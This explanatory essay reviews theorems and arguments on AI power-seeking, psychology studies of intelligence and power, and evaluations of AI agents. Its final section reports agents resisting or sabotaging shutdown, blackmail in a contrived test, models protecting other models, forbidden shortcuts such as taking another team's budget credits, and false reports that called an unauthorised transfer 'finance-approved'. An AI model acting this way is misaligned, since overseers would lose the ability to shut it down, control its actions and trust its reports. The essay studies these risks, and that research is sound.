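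The proof needs a symmetry in the environment. Swapping some pairs of states must turn the part that the agent can reach through "off" into a piece of the part that it can reach through "on". Here, swapping the off state with the state behind the first door is enough. Whenever "off" is strictly better, exchanging the rewards of those two states makes "on" strictly better. Each arrangement of rewards that favours "off" can therefore be paired with a different one that favours "on", so at least as many arrangements favour "on" as favour "off".

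For a very patient agent, only the end states have to match, or more generally the cycles of states it could repeat forever, whereas for a less patient agent the copy has to match step by step. The corridor breaks this stricter symmetry because the doors take one step longer to reach than the off state. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that few environments satisfy the strict version, but the looser one is common. In the video game Pac-Man, suppose going left will get the player killed by a ghost. "Game over" is a single end state, while the player can still reach thousands of others by going right. Most reward functions therefore make it optimal for a patient player to stay alive, though few of them resemble the game's actual score.

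An action can lead to a state with more power and still be optimal less often, as an example in the paper's appendix shows. Going north leads to a place from which the agent can settle in any of three states, while going north-east leads to a place from which it can settle in only two of them. With random rewards and a patient agent, the northern place has more power, 3/4 against 2/3. But going north is optimal only when the extra state is the best one, which happens a third of the time. Otherwise, the agent takes longer to reach the best state by going north. This mismatch doesn't arise when each choice rules out everything the other offers, as with the choice of whether to switch off for good.

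### When training chooses the rewards

Training is supposed to make some goals much more likely than others. To see how much this matters, suppose developers add a bonus to one end state in the example with the buttons. This could be the off state, to make the agent willing to shut down, or one of the states behind the doors, because the agent has to be on to do its job. The other rewards remain random numbers between 0 and 1, and the agent is very patient.

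| Size of bonus | Staying on is optimal, with the bonus on the off state | Staying on is optimal, with the bonus behind one door |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75% | 75% |
| 0.25 | 50% | 83% |
| 0.5 | 27% | 91% |
| 1 | 0% | 100% |

The theorem holds in every row. A bonus of 0.5 could go to any of the four end states. Staying on is optimal 91% of the time in three of these cases and 27% of the time in the fourth, so the average is still 75%. But developers don't choose among the four at random, and someone who knows where they put the bonus should use the figure for that case instead of the average.

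The result also depends on the agent valuing the three states behind the doors independently. If it values them equally, they amount to one option, and staying on is optimal only half the time.

Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but say it may be hard to find one that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking. That may well be true, but it is a claim about engineering, and the theorems are not evidence for or against it.

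### Agents that are not optimal, and agents that have been trained

The three-in-four result doesn't require an optimal agent. An agent that always went to the end state with the lowest reward would also stay on three times in four, since the worst of the four states is equally likely to be any of them. So would an agent that picked an end state at random. Turner's doctoral thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), draws on work with Prasad Tadepalli to extend the theorems to any decision procedure that is "retargetable", meaning roughly that changing a parameter, such as the goal, can redirect it from one set of outcomes to another. Many useful training methods have this property. Turner also shows that the more power is at stake, the larger the share of parameter settings that lead to power-seeking, much as adding doors raises the figure from three in four to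 99 in 100.

Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár studied the effect of training in a 2023 paper, *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*. They assume that a trained agent ends up with some goal that fits the rewards it received in training, and consider a new situation where it can either shut down or avoid shutdown. The training rewards don't determine how much the agent values states it never visited, so many goals remain possible. Under the paper's simplifying assumptions, the agent will probably avoid shutdown.

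This is a better model of ignorance than shuffling every reward, because it shuffles only the rewards that training left open. But a system that learns well doesn't value new states at random. If it has learned to stop when its users ask, it may carry that habit into situations it has never seen, in which case training has also shaped how it values the unvisited states.

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares had taken a different approach in 2015, which Thorstad (2024) describes in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*. In their model, the universe consists of separate regions, and the agent's utility is the sum of its utilities for each region. The agent moves resources between regions over a fixed number of steps. Some strategies, called "cheap lunches", return at least the resources that the agent put into a region. Benson-Tilsen and Soares prove that an agent with no preferences about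 a region loses no utility by taking a cheap lunch there. If it can use the proceeds to gain utility elsewhere, every optimal strategy extracts resources from the region. The same is true when the agent cares about the region, provided that it gains more elsewhere than the most it could lose there.

Their example is a universe made of bits. The agent can burn a 1 in any region, which leaves a useless bit but releases a unit of energy, and can spend a unit of energy to turn a 0 into a 1. It values the 1s in each region according to that region's weight. Suppose people live in a region with ten 1s and a weight of 0.9, and another region has ten 0s and a weight of 1. Burning a 1 where people live loses 0.9 per step but releases the energy to create a 1 worth 1 per step in the other region, so over a long enough period the agent burns all ten. If the region where people live had a weight of 1.1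 instead, the agent would burn none of its bits.

The alarming result that an agent could care about people's region nine tenths as much as another and still strip it bare depends on every extra bit being worth as much as the last. If returns diminished, the agent would stop once the next bit was worth the same in both regions. Thorstad also points out that designers would presumably set the weight on the human region, and could set it high. Benson-Tilsen and Soares don't think a high weight would be enough, because the agent would then fill the region with 1s whether or not people wanted them there. This is a fair worry about badly specified goals, but it comes from their view that human preferences are complicated, and their theorems give it no further support.

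### Random desires

Philosophers have approached the question through decision theory, which allows for more kinds of goals than a sum of rewards. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow imagines an agent whose desires are sampled at random from all possible desires. How much the agent wants each outcome has the same average across outcomes, is as likely to fall above that average as below it, and is independent of how much it wants any other outcome.

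In a single choice between two acts, such an agent is equally likely to prefer either, even if one is to conquer the world and the other is to dance the Macarena. With three acts, each has at least a 25% chance of being the agent's choice, and with *n* acts the minimum is 1/2ⁿ⁻¹. This result doesn't apply to the example with the buttons, because there the agent has a further choice after pressing "on". Money and survival are useful because they help with later decisions, and a one-off decision has none.

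Gallow finds three tendencies. One is that the agent is somewhat more likely to choose acts that leave less to chance. The expected utility of an act with many possible outcomes averages over all of them, so it is rarely very high or very low. An act with one certain outcome is more often at one of these extremes, and the agent chooses the act with the highest expected utility. In Gallow's example with three acts, which assumes normally distributed desires, the probabilities of choosing each act are about 38%, 33% and 29%, in order from the least left to chance to the most.

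The agent also tends to choose acts that leave it more options later. Suppose a game offers it a different prize each day for many days, and taking a prize ends the game. On the first day the agent will probably wait, since that day's prize is unlikely to be the one it likes best.

The third tendency is for the agent to preserve its desires. Suppose it can either keep its desires and then choose between *a* and *b*, or change them in a way that will make it choose *a*. Even if it cares about the change itself, keeping its desires gives it the better of two outcomes, while changing them gives it only one. If its values for the three outcomes are independent and come from the same distribution, it keeps its desires two times in three. This calculation assumes that the agent judges the future by its present desires, which is the assumption at issue in *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*.

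Gallow finds no general tendency for agents to pursue survival, self-improvement, new technology or resources. An agent that improves its own mind may leave more to chance, because it can't foresee what it will choose afterwards. A preference for more choices is also different from a preference for staying alive. Suppose an agent can either take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette, with a one-in-six chance of death and the same two options again if it survives. An agent with random desires will probably play, because most of the possible plans involve playing at least once.

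The roulette case shows that a preference for options does not always protect survival, but the case is artificial because the safe choice leaves the agent alive with nothing further to decide. Outside such games, living agents usually have more choices than dead ones, so a preference for options will mostly agree with a preference for survival. Gallow has a stronger argument for doubting that the results tell us much about human extinction. Other people create decisions for an agent as well as obstacles, so a future without them might offer it fewer choices.

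A real tendency can also make little difference. Gallow observes that people asked for a number between one and a billion are more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but still very unlikely to say either. Similarly, even if an agent with thousands of options is slightly more likely to attack people than to take up gardening, it could still be extremely unlikely to attack.

### Why power cannot rank every choice

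In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, the philosopher Christian Tarsney asks how much one can prove while knowing almost nothing about an agent's goals. His agent maximises expected utility, and its utility function over final outcomes is drawn at random. The draw favours no outcome over any other, allows every pattern of utilities, and ensures that the agent cares about something. Unlike Gallow, he doesn't assume that the utilities are independent.

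A position in life offers the agent a set of lotteries, where a lottery is a list of outcomes with their probabilities. Broadly, the larger the set, the more power the agent has. Tarsney distinguishes three strengths of instrumental convergence. It is weak if the agent is at least as likely to choose the more powerful position as the other, strict if it is more likely to, and absolute if it is certain to. The strength depends on what "larger" means:

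| A position has more power than another if it offers | Strength of convergence |
|---|---|
| all the other's lotteries and some more | strict |
| lotteries beyond the other's in every direction | absolute |
| a relabelled copy of the other's lotteries and some more | weak |
| lotteries beyond a relabelled copy in every direction | strict |

"Relabelled" means that some outcomes have swapped places, as in the theorems of Turner and colleagues. In the absolute case, an agent that is certain to want something will risk disaster to get it if the risk is small enough.

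Survival roughly fits the first row. If a living agent can always, by doing nothing, bring about what would have happened without it, then staying alive doesn't reduce its options. The same is true in the example with the buttons if we add a fourth door that leads to the off state. A patient agent could then never do worse by staying on, and if it tossed a coin when indifferent, it would stay on seven times in eight.

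Free information also fits, since an agent can always ignore what it learns. This is compatible with Gallow's doubts about self-improvement, because Gallow allows for agents that would rather not know, while Tarsney assigns utilities only to final outcomes. Resources such as money fit less well, because few of them help with every goal.

Most real choices involve giving up some possibilities to gain others. Tarsney proves that no measure of power can rank all such options and still predict which one a random agent is likely to choose. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. In one position, the agent can rule out any one outcome, leaving the other three with a probability of 1/3 each. In another, it can raise the probability of any one outcome to 1/2, leaving 1/6 for each of the others.

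An agent that is easy to please, with a utility of 1 for three outcomes and 0 for the fourth, prefers the first position. It can rule out the bad outcome there, which gives it an expected utility of 1, compared with 5/6 in the second position. An agent that is hard to please, with a utility of 1 for one outcome and 0 for the rest, prefers the second position, where its expected utility is 1/2 instead of 1/3. Which position random agents are more likely to choose therefore depends on how common each kind of agent is, and the argument for instrumental convergence was supposed to not require such information about goals.

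### Thorstad's objections

Thorstad argues that the theorems don't show that many agents would pursue power far enough to disempower humanity permanently, which is the claim that matters for a catastrophe. Turner and colleagues prove results about avoiding shutdown and keeping options open, but they only conjecture that patient agents would accumulate resources at others' expense. By "power" they mean the ability to achieve one's goals, which could include saving the whales. Thorstad's objection succeeds, and Turner and colleagues largely accept it, writing that they do not yet formally understand when seeking power leads an agent to disempower others.

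In a second objection, Thorstad replaces the off state with Dreamland, a large network of states that the agent can never leave and where it harmlessly counts sheep. If Dreamland is big enough, it contains a copy of everything the agent could reach by staying on, so most reward functions favour going there. With three doors behind "on" and nine states in Dreamland, a patient agent with random rewards would choose Dreamland three times in four. If this would work on a real system, people have an easy way to make dangerous systems harmless. If it wouldn't, because the agent would treat counting one sheep as much like counting another, then the number of states, on which the theorem about shutdown relies, is a poor guide to behaviour.

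It almost certainly wouldn't work, because an agent that wants paperclips will find none in Dreamland, however many states Dreamland has. For the same reason, the objection doesn't refute Omohundro's informal argument. The chess robot had a reason to stay on because it couldn't play chess while off, and that reason didn't depend on the number of states on either side.

Thorstad also doubts that we can learn much about an actual agent by shuffling its values. In his example, he values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Someone with those values swapped would rather rob her, but it doesn't follow that Thorstad could easily have become that person. Adding blackmail and murder to the list means that most ways of assigning the values rank a crime highest, but it doesn't make him more likely to commit one. The same applies to a system that people have trained, with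 some success, to value particular things.

This is a serious problem for anyone who uses the theorems to predict behaviour, but it matters less where training offers little guidance. Developers can't train a system on a real opportunity to seize control of the world, so how it would act if it had one depends on how it generalises from other situations. Random shuffling is a crude model of that generalisation, but assuming that the system will generalise the way people hope is equally crude.

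In his 2024 paper, Thorstad also objects that the agents in these models are clever enough to overpower humanity but too simple to understand why they shouldn't. This is a reasonable criticism of the universe of bits, where the agent can only add up weighted 1s. It is less fair to Turner and colleagues, whose theorems concern the best behaviour for a given reward function and assume nothing about how simply the agent thinks. The reward functions they count include ones that heavily penalise harm to people. Other functions may outnumber these, but that matters only if their relative numbers are evidence of what people are likely to build.

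### What the theorems imply about greater intelligence

No theorem discussed here compares a more intelligent agent with a less intelligent one, so the theorems don't show that power-seeking increases with intelligence. Turner and colleagues' original results are about optimal agents, and Gallow and Tarsney also assume agents that maximise expected utility perfectly, which real systems may not do. In the button example, an agent that always picks the worst end state stays on exactly as often as one that always picks the best.

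Particular abilities can still affect whether an agent stays on. An agent that can't see past the corridor chooses as an impatient one does and stays on 50% of the time, while one that can see the end states stays on 75% of the time. If developers have added a bonus of 0.5 to the off state, the figures fall to 13% and 27%. Looking further ahead raises the odds of staying on in both cases, but the bonus has a larger effect in this example.

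An agent can gain power by learning, without taking anything from anyone, and what it learns can also change what it seeks. Turner and colleagues point out that anyone could pick the winning lottery numbers, but it would be odd to say that everyone has the power to win. They describe an environment where going left gives access to two end states and going right gives access to three. Two of those three are almost impossible to find, because each requires one particular action out of an astronomical number. With rewards between 0 and 1, an agent that knows nothing and acts at random has a power of 1/2 at the start. Its power rises to 3/4 once it has found the three easy end states, and to 5/6 once it knows all five. The agent goes left two times in three when it knows only the easy end states, but goes right three times in five when it knows them all.

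People have suggested to Gallow that a superintelligent agent would seek power more readily because power would cost it less. Gallow replies that a cost is something an agent doesn't want, so the suggestion assumes something about the agent's desires. That is true of costs such as tedium or guilt, but a more capable agent is less likely to fail at a given theft, whatever it wants. It may also have less to gain, however, as in the earlier model of seizing resources.

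Tarsney's result about absolute power comes closest to a prediction about highly capable agents. An agent with absolute power could bring about any outcome with certainty, so no position could have a higher expected utility for it, whatever its goals. Near-absolute power is almost as attractive, and the problem of ranking different kinds of power largely disappears. An agent with a good chance of getting it would be tempted to seek it unless that required a great sacrifice or the agent's prospects were already very good. Greater intelligence matters if it gives an agent that chance. Tarsney thinks instrumental convergence may be of relatively little help in predicting what agents will do in a world of many strong competitors, where even the most powerful cannot hope for anything close to absolute power.

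Even absolute power need not reduce anyone else's power. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza, all so deferential that they would accept whatever toppings any one of them suggested. Each therefore has absolute power over the pizza. Conflict arises when they want different toppings and won't give way, because then one person can be sure of getting mushrooms only if the others can't stop it.

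## Whether smarter people seek and gain more power

Humans control most of the planet, which seems to link intelligence with power, but the cleverest humans don't control everyone else, which seems to count against that link. The theorems don't compare more intelligent agents with less intelligent ones, but psychologists have been comparing people this way for a century.

### Dominance as an evolved drive

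In 2019, the neuroscientist Anthony Zador and the computer scientist Yann LeCun argued in the Scientific American article *Don't Fear the Terminator* that fears of an AI takeover confuse intelligence with the drive to dominate. Intelligence only supplies the means to a goal. We tend to associate it with dominance because it helped our primate ancestors gain rank, and rank helped them have offspring. Animals got their survival instinct from natural selection, which AI systems never went through.

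Zador and LeCun's best example is elephants. Female Asian elephants live in close, cooperative groups with no clear hierarchy, while males often fight for dominance because only the strongest get to mate. The sexes presumably don't differ much in intelligence, so something else must explain why males fight for dominance, and Zador and LeCun suggest testosterone. They add that even among humans, the people who seek power are rarely the smartest.

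In *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas*, the psychologist Steven Pinker argues that being smart is not the same as wanting something. Human reasoning comes with goals such as beating rivals and amassing resources, but he says no law requires other intelligent systems to have those goals. He also thinks an AI system that wanted power would need people's help to get it, because it couldn't build its own processors, power supply and robots.

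Pinker separates intelligence from goals, much as Bostrom's orthogonality thesis does, so he agrees with many of the people he criticises on this point. He disagrees with them about whether an agent needs a drive for power to seek it. People who drain a marsh to build houses, for example, take the land from the frogs without any urge to dominate them.

Stuart Russell, replying to LeCun and Zador in a public online exchange, turned his coffee-fetching example into a simple Markov decision process in which the machine can press a button that disables a person who might switch it off. The optimal policy is to press the button, however small the risk of being switched off. The machine has no hatred, survival instinct or desire for power, and its only goal is to fetch the coffee. *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* archives the exchange, and the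 French website Parlons Futur also reproduces it.

LeCun answered that only a very incompetent designer would give a powerful machine such a goal without safeguards. He thus accepted that the mechanism could work, which makes the dispute one about engineering. *Review of Debate on Instrumental Convergence* concludes that the exchange didn't change many minds.

The two explanations predict different behaviour. An agent with a drive for power should seek it even when it is useless for anything else, just as some people simply enjoy giving orders, whereas an agent that treats power as a means should lose interest once power stops helping it achieve its other goals. If Bostrom is right, more intelligent agents should also be better at noticing when power would help. A good experiment would vary how useful power is and compare how agents of different intelligence respond.

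Most research on people simply correlates intelligence with the positions they hold or their answers to a personality questionnaire. These studies are a reasonable test of whether a taste for power comes with intelligence, but a poor test of the instrumental argument, because they rarely record what people wanted the power for.

It also matters whether a study measures wanting power or getting it. LeCun later said in a social media post, covered in The Decoder's *Apex species humans remain in control as AI gets smarter*, that the smartest person in a company doesn't automatically become the boss, and that an urge to dominate, which is stronger in some people than in others, drives people into hierarchies. The first claim is about who gets power and the second is about who wants it, and either could be true without the other.

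### Getting power

More intelligent people are somewhat more likely to lead. In 2004, Timothy Judge, Amy Colbert and Remus Ilies combined 151 samples and found a correlation of 0.21 between intelligence and leadership. It rose to 0.27 when they corrected for samples in which people were too similar in intelligence. Both figures were considerably lower than psychologists had expected. The correlation was higher in studies that measured intelligence by other people's impressions than in those that used written tests, perhaps because people who act like leaders seem clever.

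A correlation of this size is compatible with Zador and LeCun's remark about the smartest people. If power and intelligence were both normally distributed and correlated at 0.27, the most powerful 0.1% of people would have an average IQ of about 114, while the most intelligent 0.1% would score about 146 or more. Only about one in 80 of the most powerful group would also be in the most intelligent group, though that is still 12 times the proportion in the whole population. We should therefore expect few geniuses at the top even if intelligence helps people get there.

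Experience of leading might improve someone's test score, so scores from before people start work are useful. Daly and colleagues (2015) had childhood scores for about 17,000 working people from two representative British cohorts. Each standard deviation of childhood ability (15 IQ points) raised the probability of holding a leadership role by an average of 6.2 percentage points.

In one cohort, 37.3% of children who scored a standard deviation above average later held leadership roles, compared with 25.4% of those who scored a standard deviation below. In the other, the figures were 27.8% and 15.1%. Children with higher scores also later supervised more people, and their longer education explained part of the advantage. But supervising colleagues is a modest form of power, and employers give it partly as a reward for competence. The study is therefore good evidence that ability helps people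 rise within institutions, but much weaker evidence that it helps them take control against other people's wishes.

Being more intelligent than one's followers may stop helping beyond a certain point. In 1985, the psychologist Dean Keith Simonton proposed that leaders lose influence over people who can't understand them, and also over people clever enough to criticise them. In one version of his theory, a leader can influence people who score up to one standard deviation lower, and everyone who scores higher is a potential critic. For a leader who is *x* standard deviations above the group's average, the share of potential followers minus the share of potential critics is

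$$\big[\Phi(x)-\Phi(x-1)\big]-\big[1-\Phi(x)\big]$$

where Φ(*x*) is the share of the group that scores below *x*. With normally distributed scores, this is highest when *x* = 1/2 + ln 2, or about 1.2, which is 18 IQ points above the group's average. At that level, 31% of the group are potential followers and 12% are potential critics. A leader three standard deviations above the average would have almost no critics, but only 2% of the group could follow what they were talking about.

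*Can Super Smart Leaders Suffer From Too Much of a Good Thing* (Antonakis, House and Simonton, 2017) tested the theory on middle managers at multinational companies. Subordinates, colleagues and bosses rated 379 managers, 171 of whom had taken an intelligence test. Around an IQ of 106, managers with higher scores got clearly better ratings for effective styles of leadership. The ratings peaked at an IQ of about 120 and were falling by about 128. The theory had predicted a peak at about 124, which is within the study's margin of error.

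The decline at the highest IQs is the least certain part of this result. The managers' average IQ was about 111, and judging by the spread of their scores, only about 14 of the 171 would have scored above 128. Antonakis and colleagues also fitted a parabola, which must fall after its peak, so managers with low and middling scores helped determine how steeply it fell. The evidence that the benefit levels off is stronger than the evidence that very high intelligence does harm.

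The study also measured how people saw their managers, which can differ from how well the managers did their jobs. Antonakis and colleagues cite research on American presidents in which the more brilliant ones performed better overall, but the brightest won election by the narrowest margins.

### Wanting power

Intelligence has an even weaker relationship with traits that involve wanting power. The largest collection of evidence is *Of Anchors & Sails*, a book by Kevin Stanek and Deniz Ones that combines studies of about two million people. Dominance correlates with general intelligence at 0.08, or 0.10 after correction for unreliable measurement (Stanek and Ones, 2023, *Intelligence-Personality Relations Excluding Project Talent*). Including Project Talent, a very large study of American high-school students, raises the corrected figure only to 0.11 (Stanek and Ones, 2023, *Intelligence-Personality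 Relations*).

The relationship seems to vary between groups. Stanek and Ones estimate that most of the true correlations lie between −0.03 and 0.24.

The meta-analysis *Personality and Intelligence* (Anglim, Dunlop and colleagues, 2022) found even less of a link. Assertiveness correlated with intelligence at 0.04, −0.01 and 0.01 on three questionnaires. By comparison, interest in ideas correlated at 0.25. More intelligent people also scored very slightly higher on "greed avoidance", which means having little interest in wealth, luxury and status.

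People who want power might be more worrying if they were also willing to manipulate others to get it. Psychologists study this willingness using the "dark triad" of narcissism, Machiavellianism (a cold, calculating willingness to use people) and psychopathy. *General Intelligence and the Dark Triad* combined 143 studies and found no meaningful relationship between intelligence and any of the three traits.

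| Trait | Correlation with intelligence | People | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dominance | 0.08 | 64,083 | Stanek and Ones |
| Ambition | 0.05 | 46,473 | Stanek and Ones |
| Assertiveness (most-used questionnaire) | 0.04 | 30,945 | Anglim and colleagues |
| Greed avoidance | 0.06 | 29,846 | Anglim and colleagues |
| Narcissism | 0.02 | 2,634 | *General Intelligence and the Dark Triad* |
| Machiavellianism | 0.02 | 1,901 | *General Intelligence and the Dark Triad* |
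| Psychopathy | −0.08 | 34,253 | *General Intelligence and the Dark Triad* |

The result for psychopathy is the hardest to interpret. The negative correlation comes from the part of the trait that covers impulsiveness and crime, while superficial charm and manipulation were unrelated to intelligence. When the meta-analysis pooled the raw data from seven studies, with 966 people, the correlation was −0.32, much stronger than the average across all the studies. Those seven data sets are a small part of the evidence, but the difference is large enough to make the exact size of the correlation doubtful.

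The standard test for psychopathy is also used mostly on offenders, who may not be representative of manipulative people who stay out of prison. Still, none of the analyses suggests that intelligence makes people more psychopathic.

None of these traits is quite the same as wanting power. Someone can be assertive in conversation without wanting authority, or want authority without being callous. Psychologists also measure the power motive more directly. In one method, people write stories about pictures of everyday situations, and trained scorers count the references to having an impact on others. In a study from 1977, scores from two sessions a week apart correlated at 0.61, so the method measures something fairly stable. But the scores overlap little with what people report about their own motives in questionnaires.

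The questionnaires may mix several motives. Suessenbach (2017), in *A study of distinct behavioural and cognitive correlates*, argues for separating the desire for dominance from the desires for prestige and leadership. For example, a scientist may want her colleagues' admiration without wanting to control them.

Direct evidence on intelligence and the power motive is scarce. The 79 traits in *Of Anchors & Sails* don't include the power motive, and neither do the questionnaires that Anglim and colleagues analysed. The story method is also a problem here, because people who are good with words may write longer stories, which gives the scorers more to count.

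The available evidence fits Zador, LeCun and Pinker's main claim. If a taste for dominance came with intelligence, the correlations would be much higher. Intelligence seems to help people get positions of power more than it makes them want those positions. The leadership studies can't fully separate the two effects, though, because people who become leaders have usually agreed to lead.

These results have little bearing on the instrumental argument. An intelligent doctor with no interest in authority may agree to run a hospital to change how it treats patients, yet she would score low on a dominance questionnaire. Intelligent people may also need power less, because they can often get what they want in other ways. A correlation near zero could then hide two opposite effects, because intelligent people would be better at noticing when power is useful but would need it less often.

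### Why people may be a poor guide to machines

People differ little in ability compared with the gap between humans and other animals, or the gap that might open between humans and future machines. Comparing people with one another therefore can't show how much power a larger difference in ability could bring. Chimpanzees compete for rank too, but their survival as a species now depends largely on human decisions, and a stronger human appetite for dominance doesn't explain that.

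Extending the human trends leads to absurd results. If each standard deviation of ability kept adding 6.2 percentage points to the chance of becoming a leader, someone 12 standard deviations above average would have a chance above 100%. Simonton's formula errs in the other direction by implying that a vastly more intelligent leader would have no followers. The formula applies to leaders who depend on being understood, but a shepherd controls a flock without explaining anything to the sheep, and patients often trust doctors whose reasoning they can't follow.

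Pinker claims that an AI system would be powerless without human cooperation. He may be right that it would need people's help, at least at first. The weak point in his claim is that people routinely help those they trust or work for, without understanding or sharing their aims. If Patel is right that power comes mainly from authority and trust, whether an AI system could gain power depends partly on how readily people would trust it and give it authority.

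People also share many evolved motives, whatever their intelligence. Most want others to like them, and most dislike causing serious harm. The studies therefore compare more and less intelligent agents of roughly the same kind. A machine might lack the human desire for status, which would make it safer, or lack the human reluctance to hurt others, which would make it more dangerous. Correlations among people can't show which difference would matter more.

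Other people of similar ability also limit what an ambitious person can do. Someone with an IQ of 150 who tried to seize a country would face police officers, judges and rivals, some of them just as clever. Most such attempts would fail, so an intelligent person has good reason not to try, even if success would be useful. Their restraint is therefore weak evidence of how they would behave if nobody could stop them.

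Individuals may also be the wrong unit of comparison. Patel, citing the economist Garett Jones, notes that IQ correlates only modestly with income between individuals but strongly with economic and other outcomes between nations. He attributes this to spillovers, in which intelligent people benefit those around them. The national figures are disputable, because the tests are often hard to compare and richer countries can afford the schooling and health care that raise scores. But armies, companies and governments hold most of the world's power, and a study of who becomes a manager can't show how much more powerful such a group would be if all its members were more intelligent.

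## Whether more capable AI systems seek resources and power

Evidence about people may not apply to AI systems, but researchers can also test those systems directly. They usually give a language model a task on a computer, make something useful but forbidden available to it, and record whether the model takes it. Developers call a model that uses tools in this way, without a person approving each step, an AI agent. In the most realistic recent tests, agents took the forbidden option in about 5% of runs or fewer, and the rate did not rise consistently with capability.

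### What a test has to separate

An experimenter can find out whether a model is able to resist shutdown by telling it to try. But the argument about power-seeking is about propensity rather than capability, so testing it requires leaving the choice to the model. This is difficult because a language model does nothing until it gets a prompt, and the prompt may steer it toward the behavior being tested. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025) compares such tests with the attempts to teach sign language to apes in the 1960s and 1970s. When Herb Terrace reviewed videos of his chimpanzee, Nim, he found that the trainers had been unconsciously prompting Nim to make the right signs.

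Some tests of AI systems prompt the model heavily. In one well-known experiment, a model playing a company's assistant blackmailed an employee after reading about the employee's affair. The researchers had written the story so that the model had no other way to reach its goal. The experiment shows that the model can produce blackmail, but Summerfield and colleagues think it is weak evidence of what the model would do in a less contrived situation.

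Contradictory instructions cause a similar problem. A model told both to finish a task no matter what and to shut down halfway through must disobey one instruction, and a researcher may then report the result as resistance to shutdown. Summerfield and colleagues suggest repeating such tests with a harmless story, in which someone tells the model to recommend one dessert but also says that another is better. If the model wavers just as often about desserts, its wavering about shutdown is poor evidence of a desire to survive.

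A dispute from 2025 shows how much instructions can matter. Jeremy Schlatter, Benjamin Weinstein-Raun and Jeffrey Ladish of Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, gave language models a series of maths problems. Partway through, the models received a message that asking for the next problem would shut the machine down. OpenAI's model o3 often sabotaged the shutdown, sometimes even after being warned to comply.

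In Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025), Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda describe a similar experiment on Gemini 2.5 Pro. They counted anything other than immediate compliance as a failure. Without an advance warning, Gemini complied in 7% of 1,000 episodes. When the first message said that a shutdown might come and that the model must allow it, compliance rose to 84%. When the message added that this instruction took priority over all others, compliance reached 100%, even when the researchers told the model that a newer one would replace it. The clearer wording worked equally well on o3 and a smaller OpenAI model.

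Rajamanoharan and Nanda conclude that it was unclear to the models which instruction mattered more. Whenever Gemini failed to comply, its written reasoning mentioned finishing the task or saving its progress, and it often included speculation about whether the shutdown message was the real puzzle. Palisade itself tried clearer instructions, which reduced the resistance but didn't eliminate it, so the result depends on the exact wording.

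A commenter on the post objected that ambiguity isn't the whole explanation. The commenter argued that a model that tries to stay on because it can't otherwise finish its maths is reasoning like Russell's coffee-fetching machine, and that clear instructions merely outweigh that reasoning. One of the researchers replied that this is a narrow, task-dependent kind of instrumental convergence. He doesn't think the experiment is evidence that training has given models a general tendency to preserve themselves.

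The commenter is right that Omohundro's argument doesn't require a survival instinct, so the lack of one doesn't refute it. But the experiment shows that the motive was weak. The models acted as if obeying a clear instruction mattered more than finishing the task, which is reassuring only when someone has thought to give that instruction.

Models may also resist shutdown for reasons unrelated to their own task. Fortune (2026) describes a University of California study in which models acted to protect other models. The researchers suggest that the models may have copied a protective instinct from human writing or may have a general aversion to harming other agents. A model that protects another without advancing its own goal isn't doing what Bostrom predicted, but an operator trying to shut a model down would face the same difficulty.

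### Forbidden shortcuts in office work

Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Instrumental Choices*, tried to avoid these problems by making the test realistic and mundane. Their agents do seven routine jobs, such as fixing a budget shortfall, submitting a computing job before a deadline, or answering support tickets. Each job has an official procedure, described in files the agent can read, and a shortcut. In the budget job, the agent can cut back its team's services and ask for an extension, or take credits from another team without the finance department's approval.

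The prompt describes the job but never suggests the shortcut, so the agent has to discover it. A program then checks the computer's state to determine what the agent did, so scoring doesn't require interpreting the agent's motives. Some of the shortcuts, such as taking resources or interfering with shutdown controls, are standard examples of instrumental convergence, while others are closer to ordinary rule-breaking.

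Two models each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google took part, along with four Chinese models. Each of the ten did every job three times under each of eight conditions, which makes 10 × 7 × 8 × 3 = 1,680 runs. They took the shortcut in 86 of them, or 5.1%. There were 210 runs per condition, so the differences that Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues report can be turned back into counts:

| Condition | Runs with the shortcut, out of 210 | Rate |
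|---|---|---|
| Baseline: shortcut forbidden, official route open | 4 | 1.9% |
| Baseline, with monitoring | 6 | 2.9% |
| Baseline, but with vague rules | 14 | 6.7% |
| Baseline, with success described as critical | 4 | 1.9% |
| The same, with the agent's existence also at stake | 3 | 1.4% |
| Shortcut permitted and useful | 17 | 8.1% |
| Shortcut permitted but useless | 1 | 0.5% |
| Shortcut forbidden, official route blocked | 37 | 17.6% |

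Raising the stakes made no difference. Blocking the official route had by far the largest effect, because the shortcut was then the only way to finish the job.

The best evidence that the agents took the shortcut because it was useful comes from comparing the two conditions that permitted it. The permission was the same in both, but the agents took the shortcut 7.6 percentage points less often when it didn't help. A model that was merely acting out stories about rogue machines would probably have taken it about as often in both.

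The overall rate of 5.1% combines very different situations. In 18 of the 86 cases, the rules allowed the shortcut. When the rules clearly forbade the shortcut and the official route was open, the agents took the shortcut in 17 of 840 runs, or 2%. Even when the official route was blocked, the offences were fairly small. In one budget run, GLM-5.1, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, was still 500 credits short after trying the official steps. It took the credits from another team and wrote that Finance would sort out the transfer later. GPT-5.5 reported the same shortfall and left the job unfinished.

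A review of the records, done largely by other AI models, confirmed that 83 of the 86 cases were shortcuts taken to complete the job. In 74 of these, the agent had already tried the official route, and in 69 it had opened a document setting out the relevant rules. Some of the final reports were also false. For example, Gemini 3 Flash described one unauthorised transfer as "finance-approved". Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues caution that such mismatches don't prove deliberate deception, and they found no sign of coherent planning against users.

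A small follow-up tested simple measures on the two Gemini models and the three jobs with the most cases, with the official route blocked. Without these measures, the models took the shortcut in 13 of 18 runs. Three changes each reduced this to 4 of 18: a reminder to report obstacles, a clear statement of the rule in the prompt, and an approved way to record that the job was blocked. As in the shutdown experiment, many of the failures disappeared once the model had clear guidance on what to do when it couldn't finish.

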